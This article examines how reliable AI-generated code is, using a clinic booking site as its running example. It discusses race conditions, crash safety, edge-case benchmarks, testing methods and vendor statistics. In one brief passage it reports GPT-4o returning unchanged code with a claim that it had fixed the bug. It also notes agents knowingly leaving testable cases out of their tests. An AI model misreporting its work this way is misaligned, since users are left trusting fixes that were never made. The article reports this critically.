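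Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were less reliable. Of the 184 that Ghimire and Damian could check, 33 (18%) were already broken when they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. In most cases the offending code was older than the context file, so the rule described the architecture the developers wanted rather than the one they had. One project's rules barred agents from using a certain component in its business code, which already used it in 107 places.

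If a project's instructions contradicted its code, a new colleague would probably ask about it. The clinics' instructions might require every query to filter by clinic, while the 11 oldest queries don't, just as protections often aren't applied to a program's older routes. An agent that used one of those queries as a model would spread the mistake. Ghimire and Damian suggest that a rule should state its current exceptions and whether the old code is due to change.

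Once a rule was in place, people and agents rarely broke it. Of 7,480 later commits to code the rules covered, 14 added a new violation. Agents had helped with five of these, which amounts to 0.29% of agent-assisted commits, compared with 0.16% of other commits. With so few violations, the data fit anything from no difference to agents breaking rules several times as often. Both rates are low enough to support writing rules down, at least in established projects where people still review changes.

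Studies have found mixed results on whether context files help agents finish tasks, according to Ghimire and Damian's summary. In one, agents worked faster with the files. Others found little or no gain in success and higher costs. Agents seem to follow explicit instructions fairly well but benefit little from a general overview of the project, so a short list of prohibitions would probably be more useful than a long description.

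Even a perfect instruction file can't force the agent to follow it. Writing "always filter by clinic" in `CLAUDE.md` may raise the chance that each query is right from 99% to 99.9%, which would cut the risk of at least one wrong query in 40 from 33% to about 4%. The database rule also applies when the agent omits the filter.

### Does structure matter if an AI does the maintenance?

Programmers value clear structure largely because people have to read and change the code. If agents do all of that work, a messy program might be no worse than a tidy one.

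Some of the evidence supports this. Sagenschneider's agents worked faster and more cheaply on the version where the rules were crowded together. In SlopCodeBench, a program's erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.018, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). Erosion correlated weakly with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.167), and the program's length predicted that cost much better (0.502). Bloat may therefore be a bigger practical problem for agents than tangled functions.

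In the study of Cursor adopters, by contrast, accumulated complexity seemed to slow projects down, but those projects still relied heavily on people. None of these studies lasted long enough to show what happens to a program that agents maintain for five years. How much that matters depends on the program, since a tool for one weekend doesn't need an architecture that survives 60 changes. *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects*, a post by a developer whose projects last for decades, dismisses most demonstrations of AI coding because they concern software that people stop using within days.

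*The Phoenix Architecture* (2026), an essay on software design, argues that architecture matters more when code is easy to produce. Knowledge about a system's design used to live in its code, which people kept because it was hard to replace. According to the essay, much of what they called architecture was really the difficulty of changing code. When an agent can replace the code in an afternoon, that part loses its importance, and the decisions that must survive the replacement become easier to see.

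This distinction applies to the clinics' site. An agent can later split one long function of booking rules into twelve short ones, or merge them again, provided somebody can check that the site still behaves correctly. But if the site doesn't keep the clinics' records separate, a leak exposes real patients, and no later rewrite can undo that.

The stored data is also harder to replace than the code. Suppose the first version kept one record for a patient who visits two clinics, with a single notes field that both clinics fill in. A year later, an agent could rewrite every page of the site, but the database would have no record of which clinic wrote which note.

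## How well does generated code handle edge cases?

The clinics' data can also go wrong one booking at a time, in cases nobody tried while building the site. These cases are easier to think of by type, and at least these five types would come up on the booking site.

| Kind of edge case | On the booking site | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or malformed input | A patient types the letter O for a zero in a phone number | The site accepts the booking, and the reminder fails two weeks later |
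| Boundary values | One visit ends at 10:30 and the next starts at 10:30 | The site refuses a free slot |
| Time and locale | A patient types 03/04, meaning 3 April | The site books 4 March |
| Simultaneous requests | Two patients press "Book" at the same moment | Both get the slot |
| Partial failure of another service | The email service stops responding during a booking | The patient sees an error, but the site has saved the booking |

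The manager could find many cases of the first three kinds by typing odd things into the form. The last two depend on timing and on other companies' services, so they rarely turn up when one person tries out a site.

### Two patients and one slot

Suppose Anna and Ben both want the 10:30 appointment with the same doctor. The agent has written the booking page in the obvious way, so the page checks whether the slot is free and then saves the booking.

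| Time | Anna's request | Ben's request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Asks the database whether 10:30 is free | |
| 3 ms | | Asks the database whether 10:30 is free |
| 5 ms | Gets the answer "free" | |
| 8 ms | | Gets the answer "free" |
| 11 ms | Saves Anna's booking | |
| 14 ms | | Saves Ben's booking |

Both patients get a confirmation. Ben's answer was correct when the database gave it but out of date by the time the site used it. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which step happens first.

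In this example, the mistake happens only if two requests start less than 11 milliseconds apart. If Anna and Ben press the button at random moments within the same minute, the chance of that is about 1 in 2,700, so the manager would almost never see the mistake in testing. It becomes much more likely if the clinics release a month of appointments at 8:00 and hundreds of patients are waiting, or if a busy server takes longer on each step.

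A second check just before saving would shorten the gap between checking and saving but not close it. Putting both steps in a transaction, a group of database changes that takes effect completely or not at all, would not help either. By default, PostgreSQL hides a transaction's unfinished changes from other transactions, so the check in each would still show the slot as free.

The remedy is to have the database refuse the second booking, which requires an exact rule for when two bookings clash. Comparing start times is enough while every visit takes half an hour, but not once a clinic introduces 45-minute visits. An appointment from 10:00 to 10:45 then overlaps with one from 10:30 to 11:00, though they start at different times.

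Two visits, A and B, avoid each other only if one has ended by the time the other starts. In every other case they overlap, so the test is:

- start of A < end of B, **and**
- start of B < end of A

For the two visits above, 10:00 is before 11:00 and 10:30 is before 10:45, so they overlap. For visits from 10:00 to 10:30 and from 10:30 to 11:00, the second comparison fails because 10:30 is not before 10:30, so both can go ahead. With "≤" in place of "<", the site would refuse every back-to-back appointment.

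PostgreSQL can enforce this rule directly. Its documentation, PostgreSQL's *Range Types*, uses the booking of a meeting room as an example of a time range. For the clinics, the rule could look like this:

```sql
CREATE EXTENSION IF NOT EXISTS btree_gist;

ALTER TABLE appointments
ADD CONSTRAINT no_double_booking
EXCLUDE USING gist (
  doctor_id WITH =,
  tstzrange(starts_at, ends_at) WITH &&
) WHERE (NOT cancelled);
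```

The first line adds a component that lets PostgreSQL compare doctors and times in one index. The rest prevents any two appointments from having the same doctor (`=`) and overlapping times (`&&`), ignoring cancelled ones. By default, a range includes its start but not its end, which Simple Talk, a database publication, recommends to avoid confusion at the boundary. Django offers the same safeguard, which its *PostgreSQL specific database constraints* page illustrates with room reservations.

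With this constraint, the database rejects Ben's booking even if his request passed the check in the code. Like a row-level security rule, the constraint covers every page, including those an agent adds later. An agent could instead lock the doctor's record during each booking, but that protects the slot only if all code that writes bookings uses the same lock.

Even with the constraint, the code still has to catch the rejected booking and tell Ben that somebody has just taken the slot. PostgreSQL will not add the constraint to a table that already contains double bookings, so somebody has to resolve those first. Some clinics also overbook on purpose, which an agent has no way to tell.

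In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) tested how models handle rules that involve more than one record. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra a database design and asked for the SQL to make a single change, such as assigning a student to an adviser who may have at most five students. Each model wrote the SQL five times for each of six rules, for a total of 60 attempts.

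When the prompt left the rules out, none of the 60 attempts checked anything. The models couldn't have known about the limit of five, but most programmers would have expected some of the other rules, such as unique email addresses. When the prompt stated all six rules, the results were:

- 40 attempts skipped the change without an error if it would break a rule.
- 15 checked first and raised an error.
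- 4 still had no check.
- 1 was empty.

A silent skip could be as bad as a double booking. Ben would see "Your appointment is booked" even though the database had saved nothing, unless the surrounding code counted the saved rows. Most of the checks were also open to the race between Anna and Ben, and only one attempt used PostgreSQL's general solution, a strict mode that detects such conflicts and makes the program try again. Kalumin and Deshpande judged this by reading the SQL and did not test it with simultaneous requests. They also propose their own database feature to solve the problem, so they had an interest in showing that the problem exists.

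High scores on ordinary benchmarks are weak evidence that generated code handles simultaneous requests correctly. *CONCUR* (2026) offers 115 concurrency problems because existing benchmarks mainly test code that does one thing at a time.

### When something fails halfway

An online shop's refund function has to credit the customer and mark the order as refunded. If the server restarts between the two steps and somebody reruns the failed job, the customer may get the money twice.

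In *Safe by Accident*, Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) tested this kind of failure systematically. They wrote 24 everyday back-end tasks, such as placing an order or sending queued emails, and collected 9,100 solutions from ten models. A program then crashed each working solution just before each database change, file change or email, and after each crash it reran the solution and inspected the result.

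When the request didn't mention crashes, 85% of the solutions worked. Of those, 39% left the data half-updated after at least one of the crashes. The share was 8% for tasks that used only a database, but 60% for tasks that also had an outside effect, such as sending an email or writing a file, which a database transaction can't undo.

Even the good result for databases was partly luck. Python's standard library for SQLite, a small database, opens transactions automatically, so a crash discards a half-finished refund. Many applications turn this off, and Django does so by default. When Mahmud and colleagues repeated the crashes without the automatic transaction, 54% of the database code that had survived every crash left data half-updated. Some of that code used a construction that looks like a transaction but does not open one in that mode, so a reviewer could easily miss the problem.

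The usual way to avoid sending duplicate emails is to include an idempotency key with each request. The key stays the same when a program repeats a request, so the email service can drop the duplicate. Many solutions didn't include a key, even though the email service's support for them was noted in the prompts.

The clinics' site could save Anna's booking and then crash before sending the confirmation. Anna would see an error and try again, but the constraint against double bookings would reject her second request because her first had already taken the slot. A carefully written program would recognise the first request and send the confirmation.

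Adding one sentence to the prompt, which asked that the data stay consistent after a crash and that the code be safe to run again, cut the unsafe share of working code from 26% to 6% for the four models accessed online, including Claude Sonnet 5. For six coding models run on the researchers' own machines, most of them small, the share fell only from 50% to 37%. The stronger models could evidently write safe code but often didn't unless asked. These percentages depend on the researchers' choice of tasks and describe single answers from models that could not run tests.

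### Defects that nobody mentioned

Some earlier research makes edge cases look like a minor problem. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, on 865 short tasks from four benchmarks and looked for patterns in the 114 that all six failed. The last four columns show how often each pattern appeared, and one task can show several.

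| Benchmark | Tasks | Failed by all six | Wrong type of problem | Flawed or incomplete method | Wrong output format | Mishandled edge case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MBPP | 378 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 35 | 20 | 31 | 10 | 1 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | 76 | 24 | 35 | 32 | 27 |

Missed edge cases were the rarest of the four patterns, and nearly all of them came from BigCodeBench-Hard, where the tasks involve outside libraries and files. One task was to convert the files in a folder, and every model's code ignored the subfolders.

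That benchmark is also the least reliable of the four, because many of its prompts are vague while its tests are strict. Code can therefore fail for handling an unusual case carefully. Claude Sonnet 4 failed one task because its code skipped two network addresses that programs conventionally leave out, while Llama 3.3, a weaker model, passed by including them.

*RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on writing 61 whole projects from detailed designs. When the failures were sorted by error message, 54.3% were tests that got a wrong result, but this category doesn't separate edge cases, such as an empty form, from normal input. The best average pass rate was only 19.39%, so much of the code was failing at ordinary work.

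A newer benchmark, Foresight-SWE, deals with unforeseen cases directly. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) searched open-source projects for pairs of pull requests (proposed changes that maintainers review before accepting) in which the second repaired a defect that the first had introduced. The agent gets only the first request, and the researchers then run the tests from both.

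In one case, a contributor changed how pytest, a popular Python testing tool, recognises a project's private folder of installed libraries, making it look for a standard marker file. The change passed review, but conda, another widely used tool, doesn't create that file. Users reported 23 days later that pytest was picking up tests from third-party libraries.

The benchmark has 212 such pairs from 35 projects, and typically about three months passed before the repair. On average, the eleven models completed the requested task 60.7% of the time. They completed it and avoided the later defect only 14.8% of the time, so about three in four solutions that completed the task still had the defect. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 24.5%.

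When Patel and colleagues described the defect to five of the models, the models fixed 91.2% of the cases. In one task, a change of order made a library read some data twice, although users often supplied data that Python can read only once. All eleven models missed the problem, which takes one line to fix.

In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the error handling from 304 pieces of Java code and gave models tests that specified when an error should occur. GPT-5 Mini restored working error handling on the first attempt in 95% of cases when given extra information about the code, and in about 83% without it.

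So the main difficulty is noticing the case. A general reminder helps only partly. When Patel and colleagues asked agents to consider edge cases that the request might not mention, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 18.4% to 31.6% and Claude Opus 5's from 24.5% to 32.5%, but Claude Sonnet 5's fell. Having the agent review its finished work raised Opus 5's score to 35.8%, but the share of requested tasks it completed fell from 77.8% to 68.4% because some of the extra changes broke the feature itself.

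These scores, like those from SusVibes, don't show that people do better, because every pair starts with a mistake that got past human reviewers. Patel and colleagues also did not test Fable 5.1 or 5.2, the models with the highest security scores in Endor Labs' table.

### Why passing tests proves little

An agent usually reports that all tests pass before it stops, but even tests written by people often miss the case that matters.

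In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) took 212 real changes, mostly bug fixes of a few lines, from eight C projects. They had GPT-4o and two smaller models attempt each change once, ran the projects' test suites where they could, and then inspected every result by hand.

The gap was widest for FFmpeg, a program for processing video. GPT-4o's code passed the test suite in all 56 cases where the researchers could run it. But they judged only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg changes correct, so at least 46 of the 56 that passed were wrong. Programmers often repair a bug without adding a test for it, so the old tests pass whether or not the bug is still there. In another project, one bug appeared only when a table already held an entry with an empty key. GPT-4o returned that code unchanged, with a message that it had fixed the problem.

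These models are old or small, but stronger ones have the same problem to some extent. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades patches with automated tests. The maintainers gave their main reason for each rejection. According to the news site The Decoder, they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, many of them for functional errors rather than poor style. The rejected patches needed changes that a programmer could often have made, but a vibe coder who sees only the passing tests wouldn't know to ask for them.

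Vibe-coded projects can also miss edge cases because the same model often writes both the code and the tests. Suppose the agent treats a slot as taken only if another booking has the same start time. It then writes a test that books 10:30 twice and expects the second booking to be refused. The test passes, but neither the code nor the test accounts for a 45-minute visit that starts at 10:00 and overlaps the 10:30 slot.

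Coding agents' tests tend to cover error handling least. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents and found that only about half of those that could be expected to change tests did so. Error-handling code was the least tested, with up to 86.0% of it in Java and 81.0% in Python never running during the tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), agents were asked to write tests. In 15.3% of the runs, they either hadn't read relevant code or had knowingly left out something they could have tested. Running the tests showed them whether the tests passed but not which parts of the program the tests had missed.

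Broader tests help less than one might expect. *FeatureArc* (2026) has agents extend a program in stages and grades each stage with hidden tests. Even when the agent's own tests covered every listed requirement, 45% of the stages failed the hidden tests. Unreasonable hidden tests were not the main cause. In 34 of 60 failed stages that were checked, the instructions explicitly stated the requirement behind the first failure. In the other 26, the requirement followed from the instructions or the existing code.

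An undetected error also affects later work. In FeatureArc, agents failed to notice their earlier mistake in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of twenty requests from real projects. Agents could build on correct AI-written code almost as well as on human code, but when asked to review code, they could barely tell correct code from faulty code. So the clinic manager would gain little by asking the same agent, "Are you sure this handles everything?"

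### Testing a rule instead of examples

Most tests supply one input, such as a booking at 10:30, and check for one expected result. Property-based testing starts from a rule that should always hold, and a program generates many inputs to look for one that breaks it, so a person doesn't have to think of each unusual case in advance.

For the clinics, the rule could be that no two bookings for the same doctor overlap. This test uses Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, and covers one doctor's day. It assumes the agent has written a `Diary` with functions for adding and listing bookings.

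```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

# Each request is a start time (minutes after opening) and a length.
request = st.tuples(st.integers(0, 600), st.integers(1, 120))

@given(st.lists(request))
def test_no_overlaps(requests):
    diary = Diary()
    for start, length in requests:
        diary.book(start, start + length)
    kept = sorted(diary.bookings())
    for (_, end), (next_start, _) in zip(kept, kept[1:]):
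        assert end <= next_start
```

Hypothesis generates lists of requests, and the test sends each list to the diary. The test then sorts the accepted bookings by start time and checks that each one ends before the next begins.

Code that refuses a booking only if its start time falls inside an existing one might well pass ordinary example tests, because it would correctly refuse a second 10:30 booking and allow one at 11:00. But it would also allow a visit from 10:00 to 10:45 when somebody had already booked 10:30. Hypothesis would probably find a case like this within its first hundred or so attempts and reduce it to a simple example, such as a one-minute visit starting at minute 1 and a two-minute visit, booked afterwards, starting at minute 0.

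But a site that refused every request would also pass this test, so the clinics need a second rule requiring it to accept any request that doesn't overlap an existing booking.

In a small comparison, property-based tests were no better than example-based tests overall but caught different bugs. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) started from the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with about eight tests each. When the researchers ran about 80 times as many tests, 21 of the reference solutions failed. They chose 16 of these with a clear edge-case bug and had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for each.

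Each kind found 11 of the 16 bugs, and together they found 13. With so few bugs, the comparison can't show which kind is better, but the misses are informative:

- One function was wrong for zero and negative numbers. The example tests tried those values, but the property-based tests generated only numbers from 1 upwards.
- Another function was too slow for large inputs. The examples stopped at 35, while the property-based tests went up to 100 and ran out of time.
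- A third went wrong only for one combination of boundary values, which neither kind of test tried.

The researchers discarded 48 of the 468 example tests and 7 of the 146 property-based tests as faulty, for reasons such as expecting the wrong answer. A manager who can't read code couldn't easily tell whether a failure came from a faulty test or a real bug, and might ask the agent to "fix" correct code.

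The overlap test also sends its requests one after another, so it wouldn't show what happens when Anna and Ben press the button at the same time. To test that, it would have to repeatedly send simultaneous requests to the real database, and even then it could miss a gap of a few milliseconds. The database constraint prevents the double booking whether or not a test hits that gap.

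## Is AI-generated code worse than code written by people?

A human programmer could also forget to prevent double bookings, and the benchmarks and audits don't show who forgets more often. SusVibes has no human failure rate for comparison, and Deng and colleagues audited no human-written applications.

Several companies have published widely quoted figures that compare AI-generated code with code written by people. But the companies count flaws in different ways, and the method can determine which kind of code looks worse.

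### Flaws per line, per change and in total

Suppose a small company makes booking software for clinics and its programmers start using AI. The numbers here are invented.

| In one month | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Changes | 50 | 60 |
| Flaws | 20 | 45 |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Flaws per change | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The company could truthfully report that AI cut its flaws per thousand lines by 25%, even though flaws per change rose by 88% and the total more than doubled. To keep the total at 20, the programmers would have to get down to 0.67 flaws per thousand lines, a third of their old rate.

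Patients care about the total number of flaws, because an attacker needs only one suitable flaw. Flaws per change matter most to a reviewer who has to approve each change. Flaws per line seem the fairest measure of how carefully somebody writes, but the same feature can take very different amounts of code. In SlopCodeBench, the share of wasteful lines was more than twice as high in the agents' code as in human projects, and this padding lowers the number of flaws per line. However, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares human and AI code in Python, Java and C and finds that the AI functions have roughly half as many lines. One flaw in an AI function therefore counts about twice as much per line.

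Leaked passwords are a real example of a total that rose while the rate fell. GitGuardian sells tools that find "secrets", the passwords and access keys that people publish by accident. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counted about 29 million newly leaked secrets on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. But public commits rose by 43%, according to SecurityBrief, so secrets per commit fell by about 6%.

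### Where the vendors' figures come from

The claim that AI code has 1.7 times as many problems as human code comes from CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025). CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, examined 470 open-source pull requests, 320 with signs of AI co-authorship and 150 without, and sorted the problems using its own list of issue types. The AI group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request, compared with 6.45 for the other group.

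This is a count per change, so the size of the changes matters. If the AI pull requests were 68% larger, both groups would have the same number of issues per line. Studies of commits disagree on whether AI changes are larger. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that AI-assisted commits add more lines in more files than human ones, whereas *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI change fewer lines and files.

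CodeRabbit's "issues" also include untidy formatting and unclear names. Readability problems increased the most and were more than three times as common in the AI group. Logic errors were 75% more common, and gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common, which matters more for the clinics' edge cases.

CodeRabbit's other figure, 2.74 times as many security issues, is the top of a range. The company wrote "up to 2.74×", and the news site TechIntelPro's summary of the same report gives 1.5 to 2 times for security vulnerabilities.

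GitGuardian's comparison uses a more definite measure, whether a commit contains a secret. It found secrets in 3.2% of the commits that people made with Claude Code in 2025, against 1.5% of all public commits. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* makes clear that the 1.5% includes AI-assisted commits, so it is not the rate for people working without AI. Removing Claude Code's commits would make little difference. Even if they were 4% of the year's total, the baseline would fall only to about 1.43%. However, nobody can remove commits made with AI tools that leave no mark, because there is no way to identify them.

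A doubled rate per commit does not prove that the AI caused the leaks. If AI-assisted commits are larger, each has more chances to include a key. People who build with AI may also build programs that need more keys. Leaked secrets for AI services rose by 81% in 2025 to about 1.28 million. GitGuardian itself warns against treating the higher rate as "a simple tool failure", since the developer decides what to publish.

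Apiiro's *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) has the most dramatic headline. Apiiro sells application security, including an AI agent that it recommends buying alongside a coding assistant. Apiiro says it scanned code from several thousand developers and tens of thousands of repositories at Fortune 50 companies, the fifty largest in the United States by revenue. But SiliconANGLE's *Apiiro report finds AI code assistants increase developer speed* (2025) reports that the same research covered one Fortune 20 company, with more than 7,000 developers and 62,000 repositories.

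The two numbers in the headline can't be divided to get "2.5 times as many flaws per commit", because one compares groups of developers and the other compares months. Developers who used AI made three to four times as many commits as colleagues who didn't. AI-generated code introduced over 10,000 new security findings in June 2025, ten times as many as in December 2024. If developers produced ten times as much AI code in June as in December, the findings would have risen tenfold with no change in quality.

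Apiiro also reports that pull requests fell by nearly a third and grew much larger, so reviewers had more to check at once. One pull request changed how several services checked permissions but missed another service that depended on them. Deng and colleagues found a similar gap in 11 old routes that lacked a key check. Logic bugs fell by more than 60% in Apiiro's data, while CodeRabbit found 75% more logic errors in AI code. Because the two vendors disagree on whether AI code has more logic errors, neither figure deserves much weight without the raw data.

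### Counting vulnerabilities that AI introduced

Researchers at Georgia Tech started the Vibe Security Radar in May 2025 to track published vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* explains the method.

The Radar collects security advisories, including CVEs, and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. It traces the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced the flaw using `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line. It then checks that commit for the signatures that AI tools leave. Finally, a language model judges whether the suspected commit caused the flaw. This check is needed because an AI may merely have edited the same file as the human who made the mistake.

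Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* found about 18 cases in seven months of 2025, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives counts of 6 for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March. The Radar listed 78 cases by 24 March, 43 of high or critical severity.

The increase from 6 to 35 can't show whether AI code is worse than human code, because these are counts and not rates. Comparing rates would require the amount of AI code that people published, along with the number of flaws found and the amount of code published for human code of a similar age. The count might have risen because AI code got worse, because there was more of it, because more of it carried a signature, or because more people were searching for flaws.

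How much people search for security flaws can change quickly. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, found that notable organisations published around 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. In July the total reached about 2,500. These totals include flaws in both human-written and AI-generated code. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also attributes the long rise in CVEs partly to cleared backlogs and to closer attention to open-source projects that few people had examined before.

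Dividing the Radar's count by its own total makes AI-generated code look implausibly safe. The 78 cases are 0.17% of the 46,831 advisories it had scanned, although Claude Code alone appeared in over 4% of public commits by then. The Radar could trace a fix for only 24% of the advisories, so it could not have linked the rest to AI even if AI had written the code. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the low number "reflects detection blind spots, not superior AI code quality".

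He estimates the true number at five to ten times the count, about 400 to 700 cases. He points to OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 security advisories. His team believes its makers mostly vibe coded it, but can confirm only about 20 of the cases because the makers removed most of the AI signatures. This is a reasonable argument that the count is too low, but extrapolating from projects like OpenClaw can't reliably show by how much.

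Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 cases in March. That count is of little use for comparing it with other tools, because Claude Code always signs its commits, while GitHub Copilot's suggestions inside an editor leave no trace.

### Trials with and without an AI assistant

A trial can avoid some of these problems by giving similar people the same task and letting only some of them use AI. In the best-known early trial, published in 2023, Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals five security-related programming tasks. Some had an assistant built on Codex, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. In *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*, Bruce Schneier quotes the finding that people with the assistant "wrote significantly less secure code" and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Those who trusted the AI less and reworked their prompts more wrote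 code with fewer vulnerabilities.

Other trials from the same period didn't find the same harm. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list program in C, and the group with AI introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the group without it. Asare and colleagues tested 25 people on two tasks and found that Copilot made the harder program more secure and had no effect on the easier one. The 2026 post *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, about the Sandoval trial, distinguishes the code a model produces from the code a developer publishes after editing it, which is what a trial measures.

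*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 professional Java programmers. Each did two tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without AI. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the harder one was to use OAuth to count the unread messages in a person's Gmail account.

None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. Every participant's code for the encrypted connection worked, but none of it checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could pose as the server. Nineteen people without AI and 18 with Copilot allowed outdated encryption or failed to rule it out. The researchers had told everyone that they would assess security.

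Without Copilot, 10 of 22 people got the OAuth program working, in an average of 62 minutes. With it, 20 of 22 did, in an average of 23 minutes. Every working program was insecure in both groups, so the number of insecure working programs doubled. A program that doesn't run can't leak anyone's email, so an assistant can increase exposure by helping people produce more working code, even if it doesn't make them less careful.

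The study did not clearly replicate Perry's finding about overconfidence. Fewer participants recognised that their code was insecure when they used Copilot, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Most participants were overconfident with or without Copilot.

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in which 159 programmers built a small website where people register, log in and manage a list of links. One group used no AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini and one used the paid version. The researchers gave each working program a point for each of five flaws it avoided. Programs averaged 1.81 points without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences slightly favour AI but could be due to chance.

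The table shows how many of the working programs had each flaw. Cross-site request forgery is a trick in which another website sends a request in the name of a logged-in visitor.

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe password storage | 40.4% | 17.1% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
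| Poor input checks | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Gemini seems to have helped most with passwords. A standard library function solves that problem, and almost every guide to building websites covers it. Gemini gave almost no help with request forgery, which nearly everybody missed.

Programmers with more experience wrote more secure code, whether or not they used AI. People with no security background averaged 1.80 without AI and 2.68 with paid Gemini, but each group had only about 20 people. A beginner might gain more from an assistant than an expert does, since the assistant can apply some rules that the beginner has never heard of.

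Both 2026 trials used models that are now old (Copilot ran on GPT-4o). The participants were programmers whom the researchers had told to think about security, so the trials are better evidence about AI-assisted programming than about software a clinic manager makes by prompting an AI.

### Comparing code at scale

Large comparisons use existing code instead of running a trial with people. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, analysed more than 500,000 Python and Java samples written by people and three AI models. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, and it had more high-risk vulnerabilities. The human code had more problems that make a program hard to maintain.

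Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, point out that the models in that study did a different task from the programmers. The models received only the name, inputs and short description of each function, which the researchers had extracted from the finished human code, while the original programmer had also known the rest of the project. Another comparison they discuss used the same 72 tasks for humans and AI, but one person wrote all the human answers. Egli and Balebako argue for "species-fair" tests with identical instructions and conditions, and for matching a model with programmers of comparable skill.

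Researchers can also track whether real code changes later need fixing. They usually look for commits with words such as "fix" or "bug" in the message, then trace the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used this method and found that merged pull requests from agents were slightly less likely than human ones to have introduced a bug. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found that AI commits came before human bug fixes less often than chance would predict.

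*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement* matched AI commits with similar human ones and tracked them for 90 days. Its results were less favourable to AI code than those of an earlier study that stopped after 14 days. The AI commits were slightly more likely to need a fix, and their code took longer to stabilise. A double booking that appears only when a month of appointments goes on sale would be easy to miss in 14 days.

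Counts of bug fixes can also be misleading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that programmers at one large company were 5.3 percentage points more likely to publish a bug fix within a week of an AI-labelled change than after another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to publish a new feature. They were busier, and once the study adjusted for that, the remaining difference in bug fixes was close to zero.

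*From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that bug fixes made up a larger share of commits in open-source projects after they adopted AI. The share rose because the projects made fewer commits of other kinds, while the number of fixes did not reliably increase.

### Who used the AI, for what, and who checked the result

Who chose to use AI also affects comparisons of real projects. If beginners use it more than experienced programmers, the effects of their inexperience will look like a flaw in the AI. Jost and colleagues found that experience affects security, so AI-assisted code could be less secure even if the assistant did no harm. AI could also look better than it is in a project where the most skilled people adopt agents first.

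Developers also seem to use agents disproportionately for bug fixes and maintenance, according to the census of 180 million repositories. This could explain why few later bugs follow AI commits, since repairing a broken date format is less dangerous than writing a login. The choice of sample can also change the result enormously. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports 56 vulnerabilities in 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from developers' real conversations with GPT models, or about one for every 41 pieces. Fu and colleagues found security weaknesses in about 30% of the AI-written Python and JavaScript code they collected from GitHub. Neither figure has an equivalent for code written by people.

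Most of the comparisons count code as AI-generated only if it carries a signature, so unsigned AI code ends up in the human group. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) warns that supposedly human datasets contain such code. Suppose a quarter of CodeRabbit's 150 "human" pull requests had AI help and averaged as many issues as the signed ones. The rest would then average about 5.0 issues, and the ratio of AI to human issues per pull request would rise from 1.7 to 2.2.

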